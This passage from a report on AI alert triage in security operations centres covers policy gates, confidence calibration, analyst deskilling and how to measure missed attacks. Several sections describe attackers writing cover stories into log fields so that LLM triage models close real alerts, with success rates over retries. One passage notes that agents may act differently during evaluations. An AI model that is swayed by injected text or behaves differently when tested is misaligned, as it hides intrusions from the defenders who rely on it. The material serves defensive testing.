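Most of those practitioners also wanted AI to err towards false alarms. This preference fits the evidence that people tend to check false alarms but accept missed threats. But more false alarms lengthen the queue, and too many may lead analysts to ignore the tool.

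A second person could review each closure, as some SOCs already require for new response procedures. That takes more staff time, and the reviewer may defer to the AI's verdict and the first analyst's sign-off. Hiding both would make the review more independent, but the reviewer would then have to repeat the investigation.

### Whether analysts lose their skills

Most of the evidence that AI erodes skills in SOCs is about what people expect to happen. One analyst whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed feared a generation of analysts who couldn't work without AI, just as fewer people can read maps now that they have satellite navigation. Thurner and colleagues class this as an effect the analyst anticipated, not one that had happened.

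Dependence can develop quickly, though. Near the end of the university study, within about three months of the assistant's introduction, the analyst who had used it most said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." This doesn't show that the analyst, who also said the saved time allowed more thorough analysis, had become worse at the work.

Bono found that analysts with less than a year's experience had recall 8 to 9 percentage points higher than others. He thinks this is because junior staff triage more reported emails in their daily work, but he didn't test that explanation. If he is right, recent practice matters more than seniority in this task, and analysts who hand it to AI could get worse at it.

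AI may also help people learn. The security chief of one large company told Thurner and colleagues that a system that generates training material and tests had made training new analysts much faster. But faster training doesn't show how well those analysts would work without AI. Liu and Gao mention a study of office work in which people who received fluent AI help felt they understood the material well but learned the least.

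A SOC could measure this directly by testing analysts without AI on a few past cases with known answers, when they start using the tool and every few months afterward. Moosmann and colleagues' six-case test took half an hour per person. Such a small test couldn't detect a modest decline in one analyst, but results pooled across a team and several rounds could show whether unaided recall was falling.

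## Whether fixed rules around the model contain its errors

Since analysts often accept a wrong "benign", a SOC may prefer to prevent the model from closing some alerts. A policy gate does this with fixed rules written in ordinary code. In Canale's simulations, a gate ensured that 80% of the detected attacks reached an analyst whatever the model answered. The other 20% still depended on the model, and the gate could not help with attacks that never raised an alert.

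### How the gate decides

The gate uses two numbers, the model's stated confidence and the detection software's risk score. When a new signal of weight w arrives, the software raises the risk r to

1 − (1 − r)(1 − w).

Two signals with weights of 0.6 and 0.8 in quick succession therefore give a risk of 1 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.92. The software raises an alert at 0.7 or above if the evidence is strong enough. In the version that Canale recommends, the gate then works in three steps:

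1. A severe signal from a rule that fires fewer than five times a day goes straight to analysts. Examples are a program breaking out of its isolated container or reading stored credentials.
2. An alert with a risk of 0.9 or more also goes to analysts, without a call to the model.
3. The model triages the remaining alerts. A "benign" verdict closes an alert only if the model states a confidence of at least 0.9. Otherwise the alert stays with analysts.

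A cover story can't affect the first two steps, because the model plays no part in them. But an attacker can keep the risk down by spacing out the signals. Risk halves every six hours, so if the same two signals came six hours apart, the total would be 1 − 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.86 and the model would decide. A longer half-life would help, but when Canale lengthened it from 1 hour to 24, false alarms rose from 9.7 to 120 a day.

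### Adding a gate to a weak model

Canale first added only the risk and confidence limits to Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, which had lost 17 of 39 detected attack cases without them. These limits kept open 14 of the 31 attack alerts the model had closed and recovered 6 of the 17 lost cases, but false alarms rose from 2.7 to 7.3 a day. In the other 11 cases, the model was wrong with high confidence about every alert, and the risk scores were too low to keep any of them open.

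In the simulation, the gate recovered six attacks in a day and a half and added 4.6 false alarms a day, or roughly one false alarm per recovered attack. That ratio depends on the simulated company's attack rate of about 49 a day. If a real company suffered one attack a month and everything else stayed the same, the gate would recover about one attack a year and add some 1,700 false alarms. At ten minutes each, those would take about 280 hours to read. Many companies would accept that to stop a serious intrusion, but the decision is much harder than it would be at the simulated attack rate.

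### The complete pipeline

The full version of the gate is part of a complete pipeline that uses graph fusion for detection. Over three simulated two-day runs, the pipeline detected 127 of 209 attack cases. The first two steps passed 102 of these to analysts, and the other 25 depended on the model. Gemini 4 lost none of the 25 and cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day.

The best argument for a gate is that analysts would still receive 102 of the 209 attacks (49%) even if the model answered "benign" with full confidence every time. That minimum would hold after a bad update or a successful attack on the model, as long as the detection stage kept working.

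To separate the effects of the rules, Canale replayed recorded answers from Gemini 4 and from the Qwen3-4B model he had trained with one pass through labelled alerts. The table gives averages over the three runs.

| What the model may close | Gemini 4: attacks found | Gemini 4: false alarms a day | Qwen: attacks found | Qwen: false alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no model) | 60.7% | 17.8 | 60.7% | 17.8 |
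| Any alert | 58.7% | 3.3 | 50.1% | 0.9 |
| Only alerts within the risk and confidence limits | 60.7% | 5.8 | 51.6% | 2.0 |
| The same, with rare severe signals sent straight to analysts | 60.7% | 6.0 | 53.5% | 2.2 |

In this pipeline, Gemini 4 would have missed four attacks without any limits, and the gate prevented all four misses by blocking 72 closures. The Qwen model missed about 22 attacks without limits and still missed 15 with every limit in place. Skipping the model for high-risk alerts, instead of overriding it afterwards, changed no outcomes but cut model calls by 19%.

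Losing none of 25 attacks is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because a model that loses 11% of such attacks would still lose none of 25 about one time in twenty. On three new runs that Canale generated after fixing the configuration, Gemini 4 lost 4 of the 128 attacks that the pipeline had detected.

The gate didn't make the model's verdicts accurate either. Gemini 4 closed 170 alerts in the first three runs, and 109 of them (64%) showed part of an attack. Every attack stayed in the queue because other alerts from it remained open, so a team that counted only lost cases would have had no warning that most of the closures were wrong.

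### Better input compared with stricter rules

Improving what reaches the model may help more than restricting what it can do. In Canale's comparison of two detection stages, analysts received 27 of 73 attacks (37%) when Gemini 4 followed the simpler stage and 49 (67%) when it ran in the complete pipeline.

Detection found 49 attacks instead of 39, which accounts for ten of the 22 additional attacks. Gemini 4 lost the other twelve in the simpler set-up but kept them in the complete pipeline. The gate contributed to those twelve, since only the complete pipeline had it. But removing the gate from the complete pipeline lowered average recall by just two points, so most of the improvement probably came from detection.

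Better detection also creates work, because the complete pipeline raises alerts on every identity that an attack touches. It produces 4.3 case files per detected attack, compared with 2.2 for a version that doesn't spread evidence. Gemini 4 reduced the alerts reaching analysts only from about 162 to 124 a day. Nearly all of the 124 concerned real attacks. Attacks would be far rarer in practice, but a SOC would still want software that merges alerts about the same attack.

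### What the gate does to a retrying attacker

The gate reduced but didn't stop the success of the attacker who rewrites a cover story after each verdict. Within eight tries, the attacker got 15 of flash-lite's 27 remaining cases (56%) closed without the gate and 8 (30%) with it. For Gemini 4, the attacker got 4 of 24 cases (17%) closed within four tries without the gate and 2 (8%) with it, a difference that could easily be chance.

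The stories that passed the gate were as ordinary as the others. A file path that resembled a permissions check was enough for Gemini 4 to return a "benign" verdict with a stated confidence of at least 0.9.

Canale also tested the complete pipeline against this attacker. Only 8 of the 25 attacks that depended on the model had a field the attacker could write to. For each of these attacks, the attacker wrote one story into every such field, saw the verdict on one alert, and had four rounds to improve the text. An attack counted as hidden only if the gate let the model close all of the attack's alerts.

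None of the seven attacks he tested disappeared. Gemini 4 closed the targeted alert in two of them, but each of those two had another alert containing none of the attacker's text. Gemini 4 closed the eighth attack's only alert before the attacker had added any text, although it had kept the same alert open in the earlier run.

Spare alerts are a sensible defence, because an intruder who can write a username or command line often can't change what other systems record. But seven attempts would all fail about 6% of the time even if the attacker's true success rate were one in three. An attacker who saw every alert's verdict or used a better model might also do more damage.

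### When stated confidence carries no information

The last step of the gate works only if a model reports lower confidence when it is wrong. The trained Qwen models always reported 0.9, exactly the gate's minimum, so this step blocked none of their closures. Only the rules that ignored confidence offered any protection. If the minimum had been 0.91, the gate would have blocked every closure and the models would have saved no work.

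The two-pass Qwen model lost none of the 25 attacks because it closed far fewer alerts. A team looking only at confidence scores couldn't have told it apart from the one-pass version, which lost 15.

Other language models give somewhat more informative confidence numbers, but not reliably. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the stated confidence of 15 leading models and found that the most accurate one wasn't the best calibrated. Several had worse Brier scores than a calibrated random baseline, despite reasonable accuracy. Small models may be worse. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, when simply asked for a percentage, give a near-maximum answer more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

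Michael, BenShushan and Bien (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that models are overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. If triage follows the same pattern, a confidence threshold for closing alerts would send some obviously harmless alerts to analysts and let the model close some difficult ones. None of these three papers tested security alerts, though.

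Raising the minimum confidence for automatic action may not help much. In a simulation of automatic responses, Canale let the system isolate a device or account when the model's output was "malicious" with a confidence of at least 0.8. The system took 16 actions a day, 2 of them against harmless activity. With the minimum at 0.95, it took 14 a day, about 1.3 of them against harmless activity.

Canale suggests calculating confidence from the probability that the model assigns to its verdict, rather than from what the model writes, and calibrating it on alerts kept out of training. He didn't test this. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* offers some support. It reports that a measure based on the model's internal probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones much better than stated confidence does. A team that uses a hosted model can use this method only if the provider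 supplies those probabilities.

Conformal prediction, a statistical method, can put a limit on errors even if the underlying scores are badly calibrated. *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (2026) applies it to software that labels attack alerts by the technique the attacker used. The method takes n past alerts with known answers and scores how badly each correct answer fits its alert. It then sets a cut-off q, the lowest value for which

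(number of past scores at or below q) / (n + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

For a new alert, the method keeps every possible answer that scores at or below q. The probability that it discards the correct answer is at most α, a limit the team chooses.

A SOC could adapt this to closures by calibrating on alerts about real attacks and closing a new alert only when the method rules out "attack". The SOC would then mistakenly close at most a share α of alerts about real attacks. But calibration requires at least (1 − α)/α past attacks, which is 99 when α is 1%. With about eleven true attacks a year, the Illinois supercomputing centre would need nine years to collect them.

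The guarantee also holds only if new alerts resemble the old ones as if both came from the same shuffled pile. A new type of attack or a newly written cover story breaks that condition. In an investigation with several steps, each step can also go wrong. The simplest safe calculation adds up the errors allowed at each step, so five steps would need a limit of 0.2% each to guarantee 1% overall. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) looks for less cautious ways to combine the steps, because unnecessary escalations use up the time that automation was meant to save.

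### Blind spots in the rules

A gate can protect only what its designers thought to look for. The complete pipeline detected 14 of 81 cases of attack types that Canale had kept out of tuning. Gemini 4 lost none of those 14, but the other 67 never reached triage, so a stricter gate would not have helped detect them.

The gate is more likely to let a detected attack bypass the model if the attack has an obvious technical signature. Eight of the 15 attacks that the one-pass Qwen model lost were unusually large reads of data or services calling functions they had never called before. Both activities can be legitimate, so they seldom produce a severe signal or a high enough risk to bypass the model. The model's mistakes would therefore be more likely to hide an insider copying data than an intruder who breaks out of a container.

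Alerts from a severe rule go directly to analysts only if the rule fires fewer than five times a day, which creates another gap. If a new monitoring product sets off the rule for stored credentials six times a day, the rule no longer qualifies. A team would have to watch for rules that stop qualifying.

*REFINE* (2026), a system for closing alerts automatically in an industrial SOC, has a fixed requirement to miss no threats and tries to close more false alarms while meeting it. This is the right order of priorities, because a harmless alert left open only stays in the queue. But a SOC can check such a requirement only against attacks it knows about, and REFINE learns from the SOC's past decisions, which may include undiscovered mistakes.

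Letting a gate rewrite its own rules is even riskier. Ndichu and colleagues warn that feeding triage results back into detection could create blind spots that attackers control, and they found no formal, auditable way to do it safely. Canale proposes a cautious alternative, not yet tested, that forbids automatic closure of any alert containing a kind of signal absent from the model's training history. This would send many unfamiliar but harmless alerts to analysts, but nobody would have to predict the next attack.

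### Read-only tools

The assistant that Banstola and colleagues built for a university SOC can call only a fixed set of read-only functions, and code checks the arguments of each call before running it. The assistant can retrieve a ticket, search logs and look up an address, but it can't change any SOC system. If an investigation exceeds its time limit, the software stops it and reports a failure, so nobody mistakes an unfinished investigation for a clean result.

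These limits work even if an attacker gains full control of the model's output. The worst direct result is a wasted investigation or a false report. The assistant also runs on the university's own hardware, so internal addresses and names stay inside the organisation.

The assistant can't close a ticket either, so the risk of a wrong closure moves to the analyst who signs the report. A vendor's "read-only" product might still have permission to close alerts in its own queue, so buyers should ask about that permission separately.

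### Closures that must rest on evidence

AIDA, the triage system from Tsegai and colleagues, restricts when an alert can be closed based on what the investigation found. Conventional code runs its searches and records whether each one returned results, returned nothing or failed. AIDA made an average of 4.8 searches before dismissing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one, whereas the ordinary agents made about as many before dismissing as before escalating. AIDA found at least one record before every decision it made on an attack alert.

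Language models still judge whether the evidence is sufficient, so the requirement is less firm than a rule in code. In the main test, the judge overruled the investigating agent on 31 of 1,247 alerts, all of them harmless alerts that the agent had wanted to escalate. The judge never caught an attack that the agent had dismissed, and it never asked for another round of searches.

In one case from the second test, the investigator searched for a web address that appeared only once in an attacker's scan, and found only the original alert. The investigator, the challenger and the judge all mistakenly accepted this as enough. A rule in code could have required at least one record other than the alert itself, though an agent could satisfy that rule with an irrelevant record.

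Requiring a model to cite evidence is an even weaker safeguard. After Canale's Qwen models were trained on all attack types, about 99% of the events they cited on attack alerts were part of the attack, but the models still closed 16% to 27% of those alerts.

*Not Until the Evidence Says So* (2026) tested whether models' conclusions depend on the evidence. It removed the evidence behind a conclusion from each case file and compared the result with a control version containing the same number of items. A model trained for the task closed 26 percentage points fewer cases without that evidence than in the control. An untrained version still closed 87% of the cases, only 6 points fewer than in the control, and Gemini closed 93%, 7 points fewer.

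Some of those closures may have rested on other good evidence. Not all the cases were security alerts either, since one depended on a recall record and a crash test. But a SOC could run the same check before accepting a closure. If a model cites a backup schedule as its reason for closing an alert, the software could remove the schedule and run the model again. A second "benign" would suggest that the schedule hadn't mattered, and the software could send the alert to an analyst. This would double the model calls for closures.

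### Results on real logs

The gate depends on detection software giving real attacks a high risk score, and Canale's software rarely did so outside the simulation. The authentication logs from Los Alamos contain 1.05 billion events, with 169 red-team cases after the learning period. A method that flags unusual behaviour found 37% of these cases but raised about 32,000 false alarms a day. Combining the signals reduced the total to about three alerts a day, none of which concerned the red team.

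The software made its only detection within the alert budget after he added a neural network's score as an extra signal. That detection was a single alert covering 19 of the 169 cases, and the software also raised 7.5 false alarms a day. The logs recorded only logins, with no tables linking people to devices, so the software had little to combine. The red team's logins also looked like millions of legitimate logins by people using a particular machine for the first time. With logs like these, almost no attacks would reach the gate.

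Canale also used records of programs, files and connections from one computer in a test by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The method that spreads risk between linked items detected all three labelled attacks within minutes, but with 109 false alarms a day. No method found any attack within the budget of ten. Canale didn't run detectors designed for such records, which might do better. He also didn't test whether a triage model behind a gate could remove most of the 109 false alarms without closing the alerts about the three attacks.

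## How a team can measure what its triage misses

A SOC's ordinary statistics don't show its miss rate, but the team can estimate it by re-reading alerts that the tool closed, or by running harmless simulated attacks and counting how many reach an analyst. Re-reading can turn up attacks that nobody expected, but it takes an enormous amount of work when attacks are rare. Simulated attacks give a much more precise estimate for less work, but only for the kinds of attack that the team thought to simulate.

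### Re-reading closed alerts at random

In the 10,000-alert example, the selective tool closed about 9,893 alerts, of which 3 were attacks. Suppose a reviewer re-reads a random fraction f of them and recognises every attack. The chance of finding at least one is about

1 − (1 − f)³.

For a 95% chance, f has to be about 63%, or about 6,250 alerts. At ten minutes each, those alerts would take more than 1,000 hours.

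If a reviewer re-reads n randomly chosen closed alerts and finds no attacks, the team can be 95% confident that the share of attacks among all closed alerts is below about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. If a share p of closed alerts are attacks, the chance of finding none in n random re-reads is (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 5% when p ≈ 3/n.

| Closed alerts re-read | Hours at ten minutes each | Chance of finding any of the 3 attacks | Missed attacks still plausible if none turn up |
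|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17 | 3% | about 300 |
| 300 | 50 | 9% | about 99 |
| 1,000 | 167 | 27% | about 30 |
| 6,250 | 1,042 | 95% | about 5 |

(The rule slightly overstates the last figure, because it ignores how much of the queue the reviewer has already read.)

Even if 300 re-read closures contain no missed attacks, up to 1% of all closures could still be wrong. In this queue, that would be 99 missed attacks. The tool escalated only 7 attacks, so its recall could be anywhere from about 7% (7 of 106) to 100%.

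Reviewers also miss attacks. If they recognise 79% of them, as Moosmann and colleagues' analysts did, a 95% chance of finding at least one of the three attacks takes about 7,900 re-reads instead of 6,250. Reviewers who can see the tool's verdict may do worse. Analysts in Bono's trial caught only 54% of attacks that the AI had labelled harmless. At that rate, re-reading the entire queue would still leave a 10% chance of finding none of the three. Hiding the tool's verdict and summary from reviewers takes no extra effort and should help.

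Small samples become more useful when a team combines them. Suppose a queue like this one arrives every week and reviewers re-read 300 closures each time. Over a year they would re-read 15,600 closures and could expect to find about five of the 156 missed attacks. Each attack found would represent 33 missed attacks, so five would suggest about 165 misses, with a 95% interval from roughly 50 to 390. That estimate is imprecise, but it would show that the tool has a serious problem. The re-reading would take 50 hours a week, and if the model changed halfway through the year, the estimate would mix two different miss rates.

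### Choosing which closures to re-read

Reviewers can find more missed attacks by starting with the closures that look most dangerous. Suppose rules pick out 1,000 of these closures, and each missed attack has a two-in-three chance of being in that group. Reading all 1,000 would give a 96% chance of finding at least one attack, compared with 27% for 1,000 random closures.

The gain depends entirely on the two-in-three assumption. If the rules are no better than chance, they gain nothing over random sampling, and if whatever caused the model's error also makes an alert look safe, they do worse. Sorting by the model's confidence carries this risk. Eleven of the attacks that flash-lite missed in Canale's simulation were closed with high confidence and low risk scores, so a review of uncertain or risky closures would probably have skipped them.

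Facts recorded outside the model are a safer basis for choosing which closed alerts to review. A team could prioritize alerts closed after a search returned nothing, alerts closed because of text an outsider could have written, and alerts whose closure left a machine or account with no open alert. The last group deserves special attention because a mistake there is most likely to make the team miss the whole attack.

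Reviewers should still read some closures at random, to check the part of the queue that the rules mark as safe. Attacks found in the two groups then need different weights. If reviewers read all 1,000 risky closures and a random 300 of the other 8,893, each attack found in the risky group counts once, while each one found in the random sample represents about 30. If the random sample contains no attacks, there could still be up to about 89 in the rest of the queue. Sampling by risk is a good way to find mistakes, but it hardly lowers the upper limit on how many there are.

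When a reviewer finds a wrongly closed alert, they should check whether another alert about the same attack stayed open. The team should record both the error and the result of that check, because a model can close many real alerts without missing an attack.

### Seeded attacks

A seeded attack avoids the problem of rarity because the team knows exactly when it happened. If analysts report all 60 of 60 seeded attacks, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is

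1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 5%.

So 60 seeded attacks, if all are caught, can support a claim of at least 95% recall, while the 300 clean re-reads in the example could not rule out recall as low as 7%. If analysts missed three of the 60, the 95% interval for the miss rate would run from about 1% to 14%.

This limit applies only to attacks like the ones seeded. Suppose the 60 attacks consist of six types, each run ten times. If triage catches all ten runs of one type, its miss rate for that type could still be as high as 26%. Even if the team had picked the six types at random from everything attackers do, and triage caught all six, it could still always miss up to 39% of types. In practice, teams pick familiar types, for which they have probably already written rules. A team therefore usually learns more by running more types than by repeating the same ones.

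A seeded attack should start where a real one would. A tester might run a harmless program on an ordinary laptop that reads a file of fake passwords and contacts a server the team controls. The team catches this test only if the laptop's sensor records the activity, the log arrives, a rule fires, the model leaves the alert open, and an analyst escalates it. Pasting a ready-made alert into the queue takes less work but tests only the last two steps.

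The team can then see where attacks disappear. These figures are invented:

| Stage | Attacks remaining, of 60 | Lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| The logs reached the SIEM | 58 | 2 |
| A rule raised an alert | 48 | 10 |
| The triage model left an alert open | 42 | 6 |
| An analyst escalated it | 38 | 4 |

The model missed 6 of the 48 attacks it received, so its own recall is 88%, but only 63% of the attacks led to a response. A better model could catch at most six more attacks, while the detection rules missed ten.

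### Keeping the test secret

Analysts read alerts more carefully when they expect a drill, and the model might too. The Australian Signals Directorate's joint guidance of May 2026 warns that agents based on language models "may change their behaviour when evaluations are underway". A simpler risk in triage is that the model can search the ticket system and find an entry for an approved security exercise. It should then close the alert, but the result shows only that it can find a ticket.

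Testers should therefore use ordinary machines and accounts, vary the time of day, and keep their schedule out of every system that analysts or the model can search. A few people need to have the list of tests, including someone on duty who can step in before an analyst shuts down an important server because of one. Analysts should treat every alert as real until that person confirms that it is a test, or they may start dismissing real attacks as probable tests.

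After the test, the team should also keep the seeded alerts out of the training data and out of any history the model can search. If the team labels a seeded attack "exercise, harmless" and the tool later uses past verdicts, it could start classifying password theft as harmless.

Regular seeding can also reveal a decline in recall. Suppose a team runs 20 seeded attacks a month and investigates whenever triage misses four or more. If true recall is 95%, the team would investigate needlessly in about 1.6% of months. If recall fell to 80%, the team would have a 59% chance of investigating in the first month and an 83% chance of doing so within two months. A smaller decline would take much longer to detect.

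A team can test much more often with simulated logs. Canale proposes running synthetic attacks through the pipeline every night and comparing the results with a reference. In his check, every main measure on a newly generated simulation fell within three standard deviations of its reference value, so a larger deviation could reasonably trigger an alarm. These tests bypass the real sensors and feeds, so a SOC would still need to run some attacks on real machines.

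### Running the AI alongside analysts

Before letting a tool close alerts, a team can have it classify the same alerts as its analysts for a few months. Analysts shouldn't see the tool's classifications, since those could influence their own. The team then investigates every disagreement, starting with alerts that an analyst escalated and the tool would have closed.

This shows how the tool handles the organisation's own harmless activity, which no public benchmark can. But it's a weak test of recall, because few real attacks will occur during the trial. The Illinois supercomputing centre recorded about eleven a year. A three-month trial there would contain about three, and a tool that caught all three could still have a true miss rate as high as 63%. If it caught all eleven in a full year, the upper limit would still be 24%. Seeding attacks during the trial would make up for much of this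 shortage.

A parallel trial also can't directly reveal an attack that both the analysts and the tool dismissed. Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many animals live in a forest from two rounds of trapping, and their method can give a rough answer here. If analysts find a attacks, the tool finds b, and m are the same, the estimated total is

N = a × b / m.

With 8 attacks found by analysts, 9 by the tool and 6 by both, N is 12. Together they found 11 different attacks, which suggests that both missed one. The formula assumes that analysts and the tool make their mistakes independently. A tool trained on analysts' past decisions probably shares their blind spots, so the true number would be higher. An unusual attack that neither could recognise would not affect the estimate.

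The trial saves no labour while it lasts. Afterwards, a team could continue the comparison by having analysts judge a small random share of alerts without seeing the AI's verdict.

### Replaying past attacks after a change

Whenever the model, its instructions or its tools change, a team can run saved alerts from past attacks through the old and new versions before the update goes live. This is the quickest way to find out whether the update has made triage worse.

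The team has to save the logs as well as the alerts. An agent that searches the logs needs them as they were at the time, and a SOC may delete them after a few months. Saving the old agent's search results isn't enough, because the new version may run different searches. The team could keep the logs from the days around each incident and replay them through a working SIEM, as Tsegai and colleagues did in their benchmark.

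The team should run each attack several times, since one that the model keeps open in nine runs out of ten still has about a 10% chance of being dismissed when it happens for real. The team should also compare the old and new versions attack by attack, since totals can hide changes in both directions. If the old version catches 38 of 40 attacks and the new one catches 37, the new version may have missed one attack that the old one caught, or it may have missed three and caught the two that the old one missed.

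With so few incidents, a statistical test isn't much help. Even if every changed verdict were a new miss, it would take six to reach significance at the usual 5% level in a two-sided test. Instead of waiting for that many, a team can read the model's reasoning on each newly missed attack and decide whether the mistake is likely to recur.

Replay covers only attacks that somebody has discovered, so a tool can pass every time and still miss the kinds that the SOC has always missed. The tests also have to use the real model. Pandey and Bhujang compared their simulated analyst with gpt-4o-mini across all 48 combinations of text, task and defence. The correlation between the simulation's predicted success rates and gpt-4o-mini's actual rates was 0.22 for labels, 0.42 for summaries and 0.47 for recommendations, and the predictions were off by 22 to 30 percentage points on average.

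### Attack types kept out of tuning

Canale's full pipeline did far worse on attack types written after its rules were tuned. To measure such a gap, someone who doesn't tune the system has to choose several attack types and keep them secret from those who do.

A held-out attack type gives a fair test only once. Canale added measures of normal data volume after seeing his pipeline miss large transfers, so he calls them a targeted fix. They repaired a known gap, but a team can no longer use those transfers to test how the pipeline would handle something new. Teams therefore have to keep inventing or buying new attack types, which is probably the most expensive part of a test programme.

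Thresholds also need to be set and tested on separate data. Canale set his alert thresholds on three simulated periods and tested them on seven others. The recall of his tuned fusion methods within ten false alarms a day hardly changed. But with the thresholds fixed, each tuned method exceeded ten false alarms a day in two to four of the seven test periods. A team that sets its threshold and measures its results on the same month of data would miss these excess false alarms.

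### Testers who retry

To test for log injection, a tester should write cover stories in the fields an attacker controls, check the verdict, and try again, up to a set number of attempts. A fixed list of direct commands is a poor test because such commands seldom work any more.

The report should give the success rate on the first attempt as well as after the last, because most outsiders can't see the verdicts. It should also include attempts with harmless rewording, to show how often a verdict changes by chance. Pandey and Bhujang used 120 attacks for each combination and still had a margin of error of 7 to 9 percentage points, so a test with 20 attacks can detect only large differences between defences.

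Summaries need a different check from verdicts because a corrupted summary may not explicitly label the alert benign. A tester can list the facts that an accurate summary must contain, such as the machine, the source address and the type of attack, and check whether each one appears.

A team should run these tests on a copy of the system, since a successful cover story on the live one could hide a real alert. The results depend on the testers' skill, so a more skilled attacker may still fool a model that the testers could not.

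### Alarms for silent feeds

A team also needs an alarm on each log source's hourly event count, because none of these tests would quickly reveal that a source had stopped sending events.

Such an alarm works faster on busier sources. In Canale's simulated company, the gateway to internal applications logs about 23,700 events a day, nearly 1,000 an hour. If the traffic were steady and events arrived independently, the hourly count would have a standard deviation of about 31, so a 20% loss would stand out within the hour. The log of newly issued production credentials receives only 196 events a day. A 20% loss there is 39 events, less than three standard deviations of the daily count, so it could be mistaken for normal variation. Real traffic varies more, which makes both losses harder to spot.

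Logs that rarely record events, such as a log of new credentials, can still be important. To check that they are working, a team can have each machine write a harmless marker event at fixed times and then search for the markers. The search should use the same tool and permissions as the triage model, so that it also reveals a broken search or lost access.

The code should also track how often important fields are filled in, because event counts don't show whether the events are complete. If a software update renamed the field that holds the account name, the same number of events would arrive, but every search by account would come back empty. Canale recommends measuring the completeness of the tables that link people, devices and accounts in the same way as detection. A simple measure is the share of alerts for which the model could look up both the account and its device.

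### Which figures to report

The usual SOC figures can improve because triage has got worse. If analysts handle eight obvious attacks in 20 minutes each and two difficult ones in 200 minutes each, the average response time is 56 minutes. If the triage model then starts closing the alerts for the two difficult attacks, the average falls to 20 minutes, because an attack that nobody noticed has no response time.

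| Usual figure | How it can improve while detection falls | Figure to report beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Closure rate | Closing real attacks raises it | Wrongful closures for each attack type |
| Response time | Missed attacks drop out of the average | Late discoveries, with the delay for each |
| False alarms a day | A model that closes more of everything reduces them | Lost cases as a share of detected attacks |
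| Agreement with analysts | Most of it concerns harmless alerts | Agreement on known attacks only |

A team can find lost cases and wrongful closures through seeded attacks, replays and re-reading. It should report them separately for familiar and held-out types, and write "two of 20" rather than "10%" so that readers can see how small the test was.

A late discovery is an attack discovered another way, such as through a customer or a search for intruders, after triage closed an alert about it. The delay is the time from the first closed alert to the discovery. Of these figures, only late discoveries come from real attacks the team missed, but they are hard to interpret. A rise may mean that triage has got worse or that the team has started looking harder, and zero may mean that nobody looked. The team should therefore report the hours it spent searching for intruders alongside them.

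The choice of measure can reverse a comparison. With a limit of ten false alarms a day, Canale's tuned fusion method caught 63% of attacks and tuned rules caught 52%. But when he counted only attacks in each day's ten highest-scored case files, fusion caught 21% and the rules caught 25%. Ten files is an unusually tight limit, since his simulated company has about 35 attacks a day in these runs. Even so, a team should pick the measure that matches how its analysts work.

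Ndichu and colleagues make similar recommendations in their survey. They recommend comparing alert filters at a fixed false-negative rate, so that a filter can't look better just by discarding more attacks. For ranking, they suggest counting only as many alerts as analysts can handle in a day and comparing the result with a simple sort by severity. They also define a measure of how analysts' accuracy declines during a shift, but a SOC would do better to spread seeded attacks across the shift and track recall instead.

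### What official guidance asks for

Governments have asked organisations to test and monitor AI agents, but their guidance gives little help with measuring missed attacks. The joint guidance from May 2026 recommends using agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". According to Cybersecurity Dive, it also calls for regular evaluations, red-teaming, continuous monitoring and validation of agents' outputs. It recommends that a person approve actions "where the cost of error is high", such as resetting systems or deleting critical records. A SOC could reasonably require the same approval for closing an alert about an important server, but it would have to make that decision itself.

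In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published further advice. It recommends regular adversarial testing, logging and human oversight, and says that an agent's autonomy should grow only as confidence and assurance mature. This fits the idea that an agent should be given more authority only after passing tests. But the advice doesn't include a measure of missed attacks, so a SOC could follow all of it without knowing its triage's recall.

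The most detailed document for security teams is a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, in which Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) apply NIST's voluntary cybersecurity framework to AI, including AI used for defence. They suggest monitoring agents "for continued effectiveness over time", blocking a deployment if tests show a drop in quality, and deciding in advance what should trigger a return to an earlier version. For example, a SOC could decide to return to an earlier version if its triage misses four of 20 seeded attacks.

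The draft also recommends that teams review how AI classifies incidents and escalate any misclassification to an analyst. This review can catch misclassified incidents but not wrongly closed alerts, which never become incidents. The draft lists lower false-negative rates as a possible benefit of AI, but its table on detection doesn't include measuring them. Comments on the draft closed in January 2026. In November, NIST's project page, *Cyber SI Profile* (with "AI" changed to "SI" for "super intelligence"), still gave the status as "Reviewing Comments".

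Australia's Digital Transformation Agency uses firmer wording, saying government agencies "must" test AI agents for robustness against unexpected inputs, under a heading that calls for continuous evaluation. It also suggests letting agents evaluate their own output in a second round of reasoning. This needs caution in triage, because self-review made decisions worse in Tsegai and colleagues' benchmark.

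### What buyers can demand of vendors

A buyer can quickly check a vendor's accuracy claim by asking how many real attacks the test contained. To support a claim of at least 98% recall with 95% confidence, a tool must catch about 150 independent attacks without missing one. A test with 20 attacks can't support that claim, however many harmless alerts it included.

The buyer can also run its own seeded attacks during a trial, including types the vendor hasn't seen. The contract should allow this, and it should let testers try to deceive the tool with cover stories. A few dozen attacks are a small sample, but they test the tool on the buyer's own network, logs and rules.

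To re-read closures after the purchase, the team needs to be able to export every closed alert with the evidence, the searches, any errors and the exact model version. It also needs notice before the vendor changes the model, and enough time with both versions to replay past attacks. Many vendors update their models for all customers at once, so a small buyer may not be able to delay a change. The buyer could still ask the vendor to run a fixed set of the buyer's attacks on each new version and report every attack whose alert the new version closes.
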